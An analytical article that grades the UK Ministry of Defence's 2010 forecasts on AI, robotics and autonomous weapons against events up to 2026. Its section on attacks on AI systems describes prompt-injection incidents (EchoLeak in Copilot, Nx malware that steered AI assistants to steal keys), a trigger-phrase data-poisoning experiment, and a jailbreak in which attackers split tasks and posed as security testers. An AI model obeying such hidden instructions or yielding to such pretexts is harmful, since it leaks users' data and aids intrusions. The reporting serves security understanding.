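# The UK Ministry of Defence's Global Strategic Trends Out to 2040 (2010) and its forecasts about AI, robots and human enhancement

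## The report, its method and its probability words

*Global Strategic Trends: Out to 2040* is a long-range forecast that the UK Ministry of Defence published in early 2010. The ministry's in-house think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), wrote it. The report covers the world in which British forces might have to operate over the following thirty years, including its climate, resources, balance of power between states, technology and wars. A few of its 168 pages deal with artificial intelligence (AI), robots, autonomous systems (machines that sense, decide and act with some independence from a human operator) and human enhancement (the use of drugs, implants, devices or genetic methods to raise a person's abilities above their normal level). As of December 2026, a little over half of the forecast period has passed, so many of these forecasts can be compared with events.

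### DCDC and the status of the report

In a slide presentation, the UK Ministry of Defence (2023) described DCDC as an "impartial think-tank" with a staff of 70. The centre produced forecasts, military concepts and doctrine, the agreed principles by which armed forces operate. It became Defence Futures in July 2024 and, after a wider reform of the ministry, is now Defence Futures and Force Design. According to the ministry's *Defence Futures* page, the organisation's lawyers review new weapons and maintain the British manual on the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how war may be fought.

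The forecasting series goes back to the Strategic Defence Review of 1998, and its first edition came out in 2003, according to the summary of the seventh edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024). The 2010 report was the fourth edition, according to the ministry's web page and its February 2010 reader questionnaire, *Feedback For Global Strategic Trends out to 2040*. A Cabinet Office blog post (UK government, 2014) wrongly called the report the first of its kind.

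The web page for the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends (fourth edition)* (2010) gives the publication date as 12 January 2010 and records that the work informed the Defence Green Paper. A Green Paper sets out a British government's questions and options before it settles a policy, and this one prepared for a full defence review later that year. The report itself was not policy. Its findings are DCDC's own, and the ministry warns that they do not necessarily represent the official position of the government or the ministry.

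The fifth edition, which looks out to 2045, superseded the report on 30 June 2014. The series has since extended its outlook to 2055, and the UK Ministry of Defence has returned to 2040 in a separate publication, *Future Operating Environments 2040*.

### How DCDC built the forecast

The centre's main method, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's presentation, is to identify robust trends and project them forward. A trend is a pattern of change that is already visible, and a driver is a factor that causes or shapes such change. Falling birth rates, for instance, are a driver of the trend towards older populations.

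For the 2010 report, DCDC first collected trends and drivers in five subject areas, which it called "dimensions"; two of these were science and technology, and military affairs. It then tested the material on specialists and held workshops abroad. The UK Ministry of Defence also mentions consultation with allies, partners and academics. DCDC picked out four drivers that it expected to affect everyone on the planet, including climate change and global inequality, and grouped its findings under three key themes.

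This kind of projection fails when a trend breaks. DCDC dealt with that separately, at the end of the process, by describing a number of strategic shocks, by which it meant high-impact, low-probability events that break existing trends. A technology with a long record of steady improvement fits easily into the main forecast. One that had disappointed for decades and only later improved very fast could appear only as a shock or in a cautious sentence in the technology chapter, because in 2010 there was no steep curve to extend.

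The report's statements about what will probably exist in 2040 are forecasts, and DCDC invited readers to treat them as forecasts by attaching probabilities to them. On its web page, however, the ministry says that the report does not predict the future, and the readers' questionnaire describes the findings as the result of "discussion, analysis, assumptions and judgements".

### The probability words

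The report expresses probabilities in graded terms such as "will", "likely" and "may". DCDC called them subjective, meaning that they record the authors' judgement rather than a calculation. They were meant to let planners compare findings on different subjects, such as water shortages and unmanned aircraft, and see which the authors held more firmly.

A table on page 8 of the report explains the scale. A text copy on a document-sharing site lacks this table, and no percentages from it appear here. Figures from other editions or other parts of the ministry cannot replace them, because organisations define the same word differently.

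DCDC was unsure how well the scale worked. In its questionnaire, it asked readers whether the probabilities made the judgements easier to understand, or whether they found the judgements useful without them.

Research suggests that readers often don't interpret such words as a report defines them. In the first of two studies in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public to read sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and estimate the probability each sentence was meant to convey. The panel defines "likely" as above 66% and "very likely" as above 90%. Although participants could see these definitions while they read, only 27% of the British participants' best estimates fell within the official ranges.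 The range that best fitted people's own understanding of "likely" was 40% to 75%.

Professionals did better, but only with some words. In the second study, 27 British intelligence analysts rated how well different percentages matched each expression. Defence Intelligence, a separate part of the Ministry of Defence with its own scale, sets "probable" or "likely" at 55% to 70%. The analysts placed "likely" at 74% on average and "probably" at 79%, and only about a quarter of their readings of "probably" fell inside the official band. For "almost certain", which Defence Intelligence sets above 90%, 96% of readings fell inside the band. Readers therefore seem to understand the strongest words roughly as intended, but are more likely to misread words in the middle of the scale, where many of DCDC's forecasts about AI and robots fall.

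### Scoring a hedged forecast

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, shows what a probability word commits its author to. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

penalty = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose, for illustration, that "will" means 95%, "likely" 70% and "may" 40%. The penalty for a "likely" forecast is then 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not.

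| Word | Assumed probability | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| will | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| likely | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| may | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

A forecaster who knows nothing can answer 50% to every question and score 0.25 each time, so 0.25 is a useful benchmark. With the probabilities assumed for each word, a set of "will" forecasts beats this benchmark only if more than about 72% of them come true, and a set of "likely" forecasts only if more than 60% do. A set of "may" forecasts beats it if fewer than 45% come true.

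The score also rewards honest forecasts. If an event's true probability is t and the forecaster states p, the average penalty is (p − t)² + t(1 − t). The second term reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, which no forecaster can remove. The first is zero only when p equals t, so overconfidence and excessive caution both raise the average penalty.

A forecast's score also depends on how the reader interprets its probability words. If an event described as "likely" happens, a reader who takes the word to mean 60% will calculate a squared error of 0.16, four times the 0.04 calculated by a reader who takes it to mean 80%.

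The bottom row of the table shows that a forecaster risks little by saying "may". The two penalties differ by only 0.20, compared with 0.90 for "will", and neither outcome contradicts the forecast. Only a large batch of such forecasts could show whether 40% was the right figure. If ten independent events each have a 40% chance, between two and six of them will happen about 90% of the time, and a result in that range would hardly distinguish a good forecaster from a mediocre one.

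Even this assumes that someone can tell whether the event has happened. The invented sentence "Robots may become important in hospitals" has no date, so a sceptic who finds no robots today can be asked to wait. It also sets no threshold for "important", so an enthusiast can count a single surgical robot as success. The outcome o therefore never takes a definite value, and the score cannot be computed. "By 2035 robots will carry out half of all hip replacements in Britain" could turn out to be false, so it would give a planner some information. The report's horizon gives undated sentences a final date of 2040, but it cannot supply a missing threshold.

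With so few forecasts about AI and robots, and with many of them worded loosely, an average Brier score would suggest a precision that the material cannot support. Four verdicts, each as of December 2026, suit it better:

- borne out: the development has already happened, to the degree that the sentence specifies;
- on course: it has not fully happened, but the evidence points towards it by 2040;
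- going wrong: events have contradicted the forecast or are moving away from it, including cases where DCDC thought something unlikely and it happened;
- too vague to grade: no observable state of affairs by 2040 would clearly count against the sentence.

The verdict concerns the development, and the probability word determines how much credit or blame DCDC gets for the forecast. DCDC deserves more credit for a "will" that came true than for a "may" that did. An unfulfilled "may" is a much smaller failure than an unfulfilled "will", and before 2040 it is often not a failure at all.

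### Where AI appears in the report

The index lists one page for artificial intelligence (142) and four for robotics and autonomous systems (92 and 147 to 149). These five pages are about 3% of the report's 168, and none is wholly about AI or robotics. The index is only a rough measure of coverage, because related remarks on work, medicine and human enhancement appear elsewhere under other names.

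The executive summary is the better guide to what DCDC thought important, since it is the part a minister or senior officer was most likely to read. In it, DCDC expects the most significant innovations to involve sensors, electro-optics (devices that turn light into electrical signals or the reverse, such as thermal cameras) and materials. The summary does not mention AI.

This was a judgement about relative importance, separate from the individual forecasts. DCDC could be right about everything it wrote on intelligent machines on page 142 and still have misjudged how much they would matter compared with new materials. Someone who read only the summary would have had no reason to plan for AI.

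### How accurate long-range military forecasts have been

The most useful guide to how well forecasts like DCDC's usually do is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two senior officials of the US Army Research Laboratory. It examines what American writers of the 1990s expected of ground warfare around 2020. Kott and Perconti extracted 81 statements, for example that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, from five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholarly book, the findings of a US Army project and a war novel by a serving intelligence officer.

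Ten assessors, all senior civilian scientists with the US Army, graded the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Each worked independently and could skip topics outside their expertise, so every statement received between four and ten grades. A technology counted as real if, by 2020, any developed country had built and qualified a working system, put one on sale, or used one, even experimentally. Where the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view rather than a simple average, and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best. Six of the eight assessors who graded the unmanned tank gave it 1, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it 0.

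The average accuracy was 0.76. Forecasts about information, which covered sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command and control, scored 0.87. Those about physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles, scored 0.65, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Seven years later, Kott and Perconti (2025) restated the result for the NATO Defense College in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* as 76% or better, depending on the definition of an accurate forecast.

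*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) found a similar split in older forecasts. A panel rated 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had in 1967 thought very likely by the end of the century. It judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communications. Albright's explanation was that by 1967 computing power had been growing, and its cost falling, steadily enough for forecasters to extend the trends. If that is right, DCDC's method of projecting trends should have worked best in computing, the area to which AI belongs.

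The figure of 0.76 is still a generous benchmark, because the test requires only that a technology exist somewhere in working order. Forecasts about how widely a technology will spread, or how it will affect armies and jobs, have to meet a harder test. Timing matters too. Kott and Perconti also cite a success rate of just 14% for technology forecasts that looked 11 years or more ahead, where the event had to happen reasonably close to the predicted year.

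Kott and Perconti's treatment of hedges and vague statements also limits the comparison. They deleted the hedges, so that "it is possible that X" became "X will be available", and left out statements too vague to assess. Applied to the 2010 report, that procedure would change every "may" to "will" and exclude the vaguest sentences. DCDC would then get full credit or full blame for possibilities it had only mentioned, depending on whether they happened.

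Forecasters can also err in a consistent direction. The article *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes a tendency in the US military to expect too much of new equipment, and attributes it to habits of thought, a "can-do" culture and competition for money between services and programmes. Competition for money should have less influence on a think tank that isn't selling a weapon. For AI, the executive summary points to the opposite error, expecting too little.

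Kott and Perconti's method cannot detect that error, because they counted forecasts that failed to come true but not technologies that arrived without a forecast. They call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study. They argue that a country that fails to anticipate an important military technology may first meet it in the hands of an adversary. The absence of AI from DCDC's executive summary would not count against the report on their measure.

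## Predictions about machine intelligence

DCDC's forecasts about machine intelligence are on page 142 and a few nearby pages of the report. They cover how researchers would build intelligent machines, what people would use them for and what dangers they would bring. DCDC predicted the uses and dangers much more accurately than how the machines would be built.

### Reverse engineering the brain

DCDC expected researchers to map or "reverse engineer" the human brain and derive "neural models" from it (p. 142). Until then, software that recognised emotion, language and faces would serve as a substitute. The idea was respectable in 2010 because the brain was the only known example of general intelligence, and copying it seemed a natural way to build another. Henry Markram, who led a Swiss project to simulate brain tissue, had said in 2009 that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within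 ten years.

Progress has been much slower than that. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which Markram helped to found, ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. It produced brain atlases and computing tools, but no simulation of a whole human brain. Other teams have concentrated on connectomes, which map individual neurons and the connections between them. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published one for an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections.

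A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Even a complete map would not be a working model, because a wiring diagram does not show how connections change as an animal learns. The approach does work on a small scale. Researchers have used the fly map to build a simple simulation that correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and set off feeding.

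Engineers built the AI systems of 2026 in a different way. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is an artificial neural network that has learned to predict text. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds them up and passes the total through a simple function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a further adjustable number. The weights start out random. During training, the network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training program then looks up the one that actually followed and calculates a penalty:

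penalty = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. If p is 0.25, the penalty is 1.39, and if p rises to 0.5, it falls to 0.69. The program works out how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, nudges all the weights in the direction that reduces it, and repeats the process over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on human ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable results. No step requires a map of a brain.

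A generous reader might give DCDC credit for the phrase "neural models", which sounds close to "neural networks". This reading has some merit, because today's networks descend from work inspired by the brain. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, and in 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima based an image-recognition network on what biologists had learned about the visual cortex.

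But these borrowings were decades old by 2010, so they cannot be results of the research DCDC was forecasting. The later advances came mainly from more data, faster chips and better network designs, such as the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 to translate text. Backpropagation, the usual method of calculating changes to the weights, sends error signals backwards through the network, and neuroscientists have not shown that the brain does the same. Similar wording is not enough reason to credit DCDC with predicting neural networks.

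The forecast also underestimated the importance of language. DCDC treated language recognition as a stopgap until brain-based models arrived, but language turned out to be the main route to general-purpose AI. The stopgaps did arrive, and face recognition, for example, now unlocks phones. The verdict on the brain-based route is *going wrong*. Brain mapping could still produce a useful form of AI before 2040, but other methods have already done so.

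The UK Ministry of Defence's *GST 7* (2024), the seventh edition of the series, still treats imitating the brain as a possible route to better AI. It suggests that neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons, could drive revolutionary advances by 2055. The leading models of 2026 run on graphics processors and other chips that do not imitate neurons.

### Pattern recognition and decision support

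DCDC expected AI to be useful for pattern recognition in the short term and for knowledge management and decision support in the longer term (page 142). The uses spread in roughly that order. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. By 2015 a Microsoft network had an error rate of 4.9% on the same set of photographs, below the 5.1% estimated for a person. The ministry was slow to recognise this progress, and in its 2024 edition it still described AI as likely to surpass humans on image-based tasks by 2030.

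Software can score well on a test without having found the right pattern. The UK Ministry of Defence gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Some programs that sorted patients by their chest X-rays rated people scanned lying down as more seriously ill than people scanned standing up. The severe cases in the training data came from critically ill patients, who were lying down, so the programs had learned a real pattern that reflected posture as well as disease.

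DCDC has since used AI for knowledge management itself. While preparing the 2024 edition, its staff used it to review literature and had approval to test large language models, though they always checked the results. In its 2026 publication on the year 2040, the UK Ministry of Defence expects AI to become an increasingly core part of military decision-making. The verdict on both parts of the forecast is *borne out*. DCDC did not say how widespread either use had to be, but both are now common enough to meet any reasonable threshold.

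### Machines that answer questions

On pages 139 to 140, DCDC made a more specific forecast: people would be able to query knowledge bases in something close to natural language. It expected this to come from the "semantic web", an idea Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, had promoted since the late 1990s.

An ordinary web page is written for people. A computer can display the sentence "HMS Daring is based in Portsmouth" without any record that Daring is a ship or Portsmouth a place. On the semantic web, publishers would add such facts in a standard form, as statements with a subject, a relation and an object:

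- HMS Daring – is a – destroyer
- destroyer – is a kind of – warship
- HMS Daring – has home port – Portsmouth

Each item has a unique identifier, so software can tell Portsmouth in Hampshire from Portsmouth in Virginia. A shared vocabulary, called an ontology, defines the relations and the rules for combining them. If a user asks which warships are based in Portsmouth, a program can infer from the first two statements that Daring is a warship, match this with the third and return the ship's name, even if no one has written that answer down. If publishers everywhere used compatible labels, the whole web would work as one database.

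Most of them never did the labelling, which takes effort and often benefits someone else. Different organisations also describe the same things in different ways, and much of what people want to know, such as why a treaty failed, does not fit into short statements of fact. The technique succeeded where one organisation or community could maintain the labels. Google introduced its Knowledge Graph, a large database of people, places and things, in 2012, and volunteers have built a public equivalent called Wikidata.

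Language models avoided the labelling problem because they learn from ordinary text. A model predicts the next word in millions of passages about ships more accurately if its weights capture which ships are destroyers and where they are based. The same training gives it the grammar and vocabulary to understand a question and phrase a reply. IBM's Watson gave an early sign that plain text might be enough when it beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, a year after the report came out. Watson drew mostly on ordinary documents, though it also used structured databases.

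The semantic web had an advantage over language models, because a program that answers from labelled statements can show exactly which ones it used and returns nothing if the fact is missing. A language model stores its knowledge across billions of weights, with no separate entry for each fact, and can produce a fluent but false answer. Developers reduce this problem by having the model search for documents first and answer from what it finds. Some systems also have the model translate a question into a formal database query, which brings back part of Berners-Lee's design.

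The predicted result is *borne out*, though DCDC chose the wrong mechanism. If anything, the forecast was too modest. "Near" natural language suggests that people would have to adjust their questions to suit the machine, but the systems of 2026 cope with slang, spelling mistakes, speech and pictures, in dozens of languages. The forecast also gave no indication that machines would add to knowledge. A knowledge base can only return what someone has put into it, whereas current models also write and run software, carry out long tasks as agents and prove new mathematical theorems.

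### Attacks on AI systems

DCDC wrote on page 142 that reliance on AI "will" create vulnerabilities and that adversaries are "likely" to exploit them. This forecast is about attacks on AI systems, in which someone turns a victim's own AI against them or makes it fail. Evidence of attacks that use AI as a tool against other targets does not support the forecast.

A common weakness of language models is that they receive their instructions and the material they are working on as a single stream of text. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a document or email and hope that the model obeys them, which security specialists call prompt injection. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked the assistant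 a question, it could retrieve the email, follow the hidden instructions and pass internal data to the attacker. Microsoft repaired the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

Two months later, criminals inserted malicious code into versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. When developers installed these versions, the code instructed AI assistants already on their computers to search the files for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The thieves exploited access that the developers had given their assistants for convenience, which is very close to what DCDC had described.

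Attackers can also interfere with a model before anyone uses it, by planting material in its training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on this technique, known as data poisoning. They trained models of different sizes on text that included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger ones were trained on far more clean text. The experiment tested a harmless effect and does not show that the same number of documents would be enough to produce a more dangerous one.

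In March 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence named data poisoning, manipulation and sabotage as threats to military AI. It also warned that if commanders come to distrust their systems, they may make mistakes or react too early, and a crisis could escalate unintentionally. An adversary could therefore benefit even if commanders only suspect an attack.

Both halves of the forecast are *borne out*. DCDC deserves particular credit for writing "will", because few organisations in 2010 relied on AI enough for the problem to be obvious.

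### "Non-human like" intelligence and cyber attacks

DCDC expected "non-human like" intelligence to change cyber technology by 2040 (page 151). The best-documented early case of a cyberattack made with AI is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described that November. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, including looking for weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting the stolen data. People stepped in at a handful of decision points.

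Before the operators could use the AI model to carry out attacks, they had to attack the model itself. They got past its safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces and posing as a security firm running tests.

Defenders use the same abilities. In July 2025 Google said that its agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that attackers were preparing to exploit. Attackers and defenders both now use AI, so the forecast on page 151 has come true well ahead of its date.

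The description "non-human like" is hard to reconcile with page 142, because a machine built by reverse engineering the human brain should be human-like, at least in its basic workings. DCDC may have had different machines in mind for different purposes, but a planner would have had trouble deciding which to prepare for. Of the two descriptions, "non-human like" is closer to what happened, though not a perfect fit. Language models learn from human writing and can pass for people in conversation. Yet the agent in the espionage campaign made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human team could match. It also sometimes reported obtaining login details that did not work.

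### How the ministry revised its view

In the fifth edition (2014), the UK Ministry of Defence stopped attaching probabilities to its findings, saying they could be "misleading and simplistic". That edition discussed AI mainly under "Automation and work", one of its 13 themes, and said it would improve robots and customer services. AI had no theme of its own. DCDC thought advances in AI were likely to make a virtual telephone operator indistinguishable from a human one by 2045.

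That forecast now looks very cautious. In a test published in 2025 by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, people held five-minute text conversations with a human and a machine at the same time, then had to say which was which. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, they picked it as the human 73% of the time. The test isn't conclusive, because a telephone operator also needs a convincing voice and has to solve the caller's problem, but it came 20 years before DCDC's date.

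In the same edition, the ministry was more perceptive about data. It noted that the share of the world's information in digital form had risen from 25% in 2000 to more than 98%, and projected that digital information would increase 20,000-fold by 2045. It expected analysts to use this information to predict crime, population movements and the effects of climate change. The ministry had identified the data that modern AI would depend on, but discussed it in a chapter on information, separately from the machines that would learn from it.

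In the sixth edition, published in 2018, the UK Ministry of Defence listed "Harnessing artificial intelligence" as one of 16 focus areas with the potential for profound change to humanity. AI had its own heading in the executive summary, which had not mentioned it in 2010. The ministry expected machines to become able to perceive, reason, learn and plan. It had identified reliance on AI as the danger in 2010, but now warned that failing to understand AI could create vulnerabilities and give competitors an advantage. City Security Magazine's *Global Strategic Trends for security* also quotes the edition's warning that "rogue actors" could use AI maliciously.

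The 2024 edition of Global Strategic Trends bases its analysis on 22 trends, one of which is that societies and economies will become increasingly dependent on AI. In a section on AI, the ministry writes that the technology is developing faster than the rules and institutions meant to govern it. The ministry also placed AI that can write its own code in "the longer term", called it "not an implausible development" and suggested that it could transform computer games. This part of the section aged quickly, because two years later AI was writing much of the code at the companies that develop it.

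*Future Operating Environments 2040*, of March 2026, allows the most direct comparison, because it covers the same year as the 2010 report. The UK Ministry of Defence tested its findings against five imagined routes to a future world order, taken from the 2024 edition, and sorted them into three classes:

- "good bets" appear consistently in all the futures, and military planners should address them directly;
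- "probable bets" appear in many of the futures, and it would be prudent to address them;
- "high impact, low probability" bets are unlikely but would have profound consequences, so planners should prepare for them or knowingly accept the risk.

Global Strategic Trends treats it as likely that AI will play a growing role in military decisions and that people and AI working together will outperform either alone. It lists artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, among the low-probability, high-impact developments. In that scenario, superintelligence "replaces artificial general intelligence" and some adopt it more than others. The wording presupposes that general intelligence, roughly the ability to do most intellectual work as well as a person, will already exist by then. Elsewhere, the publication calls the step from general intelligence to superintelligence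 "feasible by 2040".

In 2010, DCDC forecast brain-based models and some useful software for 2040. The ministry now tells planners to consider machines that surpass their makers by the same year. But the 2024 edition's "good bets" are findings that recur in all five of the ministry's own scenarios. They are not probabilities, and no one will be able to score them as such. The scenarios differ mainly in how states and other powers get on with one another: in one they cooperate against existential threats, and in another they split into rival economies and go to war. A good bet is therefore robust to different kinds of politics, but it may be much less robust to AI that advances faster than the edition assumes, which is the possibility that the 2010 report handled worst.

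## Predictions about military robots and autonomous weapons

DCDC was bolder about military machines than about machine intelligence in general. On page 148, it wrote that there "will" be "pervasive and dramatic growth" in unmanned, autonomous and intelligent systems, up to swarms able to act without human authorisation. It also expected problems for their operators and for the law governing them, and described how robots might help to defeat a Western force.

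### The spread of drones

In early 2010 only the United States, Israel and Britain had used armed drones in combat, and the Royal Air Force had a handful over Afghanistan. By 2026 drones had become the main weapon of the war in Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says they carry out over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). According to StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026), Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 Russian targets in June 2026 and killed or wounded nearly 30,000 troops. None of these figures comes from a neutral count, and a pilot's video of an explosion does not always show what the explosion destroyed.

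Long-range attacks have grown as well. In August, Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Ukraine was sending more than 300 long-range drones a day against targets in Russia and that President Volodymyr Zelensky wanted 1,000. On 28 August, Russia attacked Ukraine with 96 strike drones, about 70% of them jet-powered. Drones have also spread to wars between much poorer forces. In Sudan, they caused 80% of civilian deaths in 2026, according to United Nations figures in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

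The forecast of growth is *borne out*, and DCDC deserves full credit for writing "will".

### How much the drones decide for themselves

Most of these machines are remotely piloted. The pilot of a typical small attack drone wears goggles, sees through the drone's camera and flies it into the target. The radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres because of jamming or because the drone has dropped below the horizon. Some crews avoid this by using a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed and keeps the pilot in control throughout the flight.

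Others let the drone guide itself over the last stretch. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and a small onboard computer tracks its shape from image to image and steers towards it, even if the link to the pilot fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At a 75% hit rate, a crew needs an average of 1.3 drones per hit, compared with nearly seven at 15%. That reduction gives both armies a strong reason to automate the final approach, although a person still chooses what to attack.

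A weapon that chooses its own targets compares what its sensors detect with a stored description and attacks a match without anyone's approval. Simple versions existed before the report. Israel's Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it. A radar is easy to recognise because it emits a distinctive signal. Telling a tank from a tractor by camera is harder, and telling a soldier from a civilian is harder still.

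Incomplete evidence suggests that such weapons now attack targets other than radars. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether one had killed anybody in that mode. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that searches for and selects targets itself. In December 2026 Kryzhanivska relayed reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, using a computer that costs about $100. Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that had autonomous guidance, and the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin believes Russia is using daytime raids on the city to calibrate the system.

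Other accounts seem to contradict this. NPR reported in November 2026 that humans remained in control, though very remotely. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes AI that helps drones navigate under jamming and recognise targets but cannot yet fully replace the operator. But campaigners believe that armies have already tested or used "killer robots" in Ukraine and Gaza, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

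Distinguishing what these weapons can do from how they are used resolves much of the disagreement. A few designs can probably attack on their own, but nearly all strikes still involve a person. Investigators will struggle to be more exact, because they can learn from a wreck what the software was able to do but not whether someone approved the last target.

Swarms, in which machines share information and divide the work among themselves, are at an earlier stage. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian troops had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 combat operations, usually with only three drones. Soldiers set the target and authorised the attack, and the drones worked out when each should strike.

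McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, considers it plausible that a battlefield will have hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones within the next few years. The forecast of swarms that act without authorisation is *on course*, with 14 years left.

### One operator, many machines

DCDC expected people to struggle to control many systems at once and to interpret the data they produce. The problem with data appeared within weeks of publication. On 21 February 2010, a crew in Nevada used an American Predator drone to follow a convoy in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, for several hours while handling video, radio calls and text messages with analysts in Florida. Warnings that children were in the vehicles did not get through clearly. Helicopters attacked, killing as many as 23 civilians, and American officers later blamed the failure partly on information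 overload.

Researchers on human–robot interaction have a simple formula for the control problem. Suppose an operator can leave a robot alone for a time N before its performance drops too far, and then has to spend a time I putting it right. The greatest number of robots that one person can handle, called the fan-out, is:

fan-out = (N + I) / I = 1 + N/I

A drone that needs constant steering has an N of zero, so its fan-out is one. A drone that flies itself for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of ten. The real limit is lower, because two drones sometimes need help at the same time and a person can't work at full capacity for hours.

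Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested the limit in a simulation published in 2007. They asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight towards new targets. The missiles flew themselves, so participants only had to make decisions about them. Participants' performance and awareness of the situation got markedly worse with 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that people begin to fail once they are busy about 70% of the time, which would cut a theoretical fan-out of ten to about seven.

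One person can supervise many more robots when the machines are more capable. In 2021 the US research agency DARPA ran trials at an army base in which one commander supervised more than 100 ground and air robots in a mock town. The commander gave orders to groups of robots, such as to surround a building, and the robots worked out the details. Julie Adams and colleagues analysed the trials and found that the commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time. However, the commander was not under fire, and mistakes could not kill bystanders.

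Combat has lagged far behind. When Ukraine attacked Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 with 117 drones smuggled in on lorries, Zelensky said that a corresponding number of pilots had taken part. Swarmer's software reduced the crew needed for one operation from nine people to three, according to The Wall Street Journal, but the usual swarm was only three drones, so there were still as many people as drones.

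Higher fan-out also gives the supervisor less time for each decision. If one person oversees 100 drones and each reports a possible target every ten minutes, ten requests arrive every minute, which leaves six seconds for each. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who described cursory human checks in Gaza. They said they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, although they knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for analysts. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, since people ordered and carried out the strikes.

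The forecast is *borne out* for both control and data. Better autonomy may ease the strain on operators before 2040, mainly by giving them fewer decisions to make.

### The legal argument

On pages 90 and 149, DCDC predicted that compliance with the law of armed conflict would determine how widely forces use autonomous systems, that law would change more slowly than technology, and that a code of ethics was "likely" but some actors would ignore it.

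The argument about compliance starts from an attacker's two duties: to distinguish civilians from military targets, and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage expected. A machine could meet the first duty fairly easily when shooting down missiles over open sea, but could do very badly in a crowded street. The second is harder to automate anywhere, because it requires comparing unlike things, such as a bridge and the lives of the people near it. If armed forces obey the law, they will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons can meet both duties.

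DCDC drew on *Autonomous Military Robotics: Risk, Ethics, and Design*, which Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney of California Polytechnic State University wrote for the US Office of Naval Research in 2008. Lin and his colleagues took seriously the idea that robots might behave better than soldiers. A robot does not panic or seek revenge, and its owner can let it wait for a clearer view of a target, because losing it costs only money. But they warned that modern software is too large for any one person to understand fully, and that tests cannot reproduce every situation in a war. They cited an automated anti-aircraft gun that killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise in 2007.

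Lin, Bekey and Abney proposed that designers start by building the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may fire, into robots. Because rules can conflict or fail to cover a case, they favoured combining rules with learning from experience.

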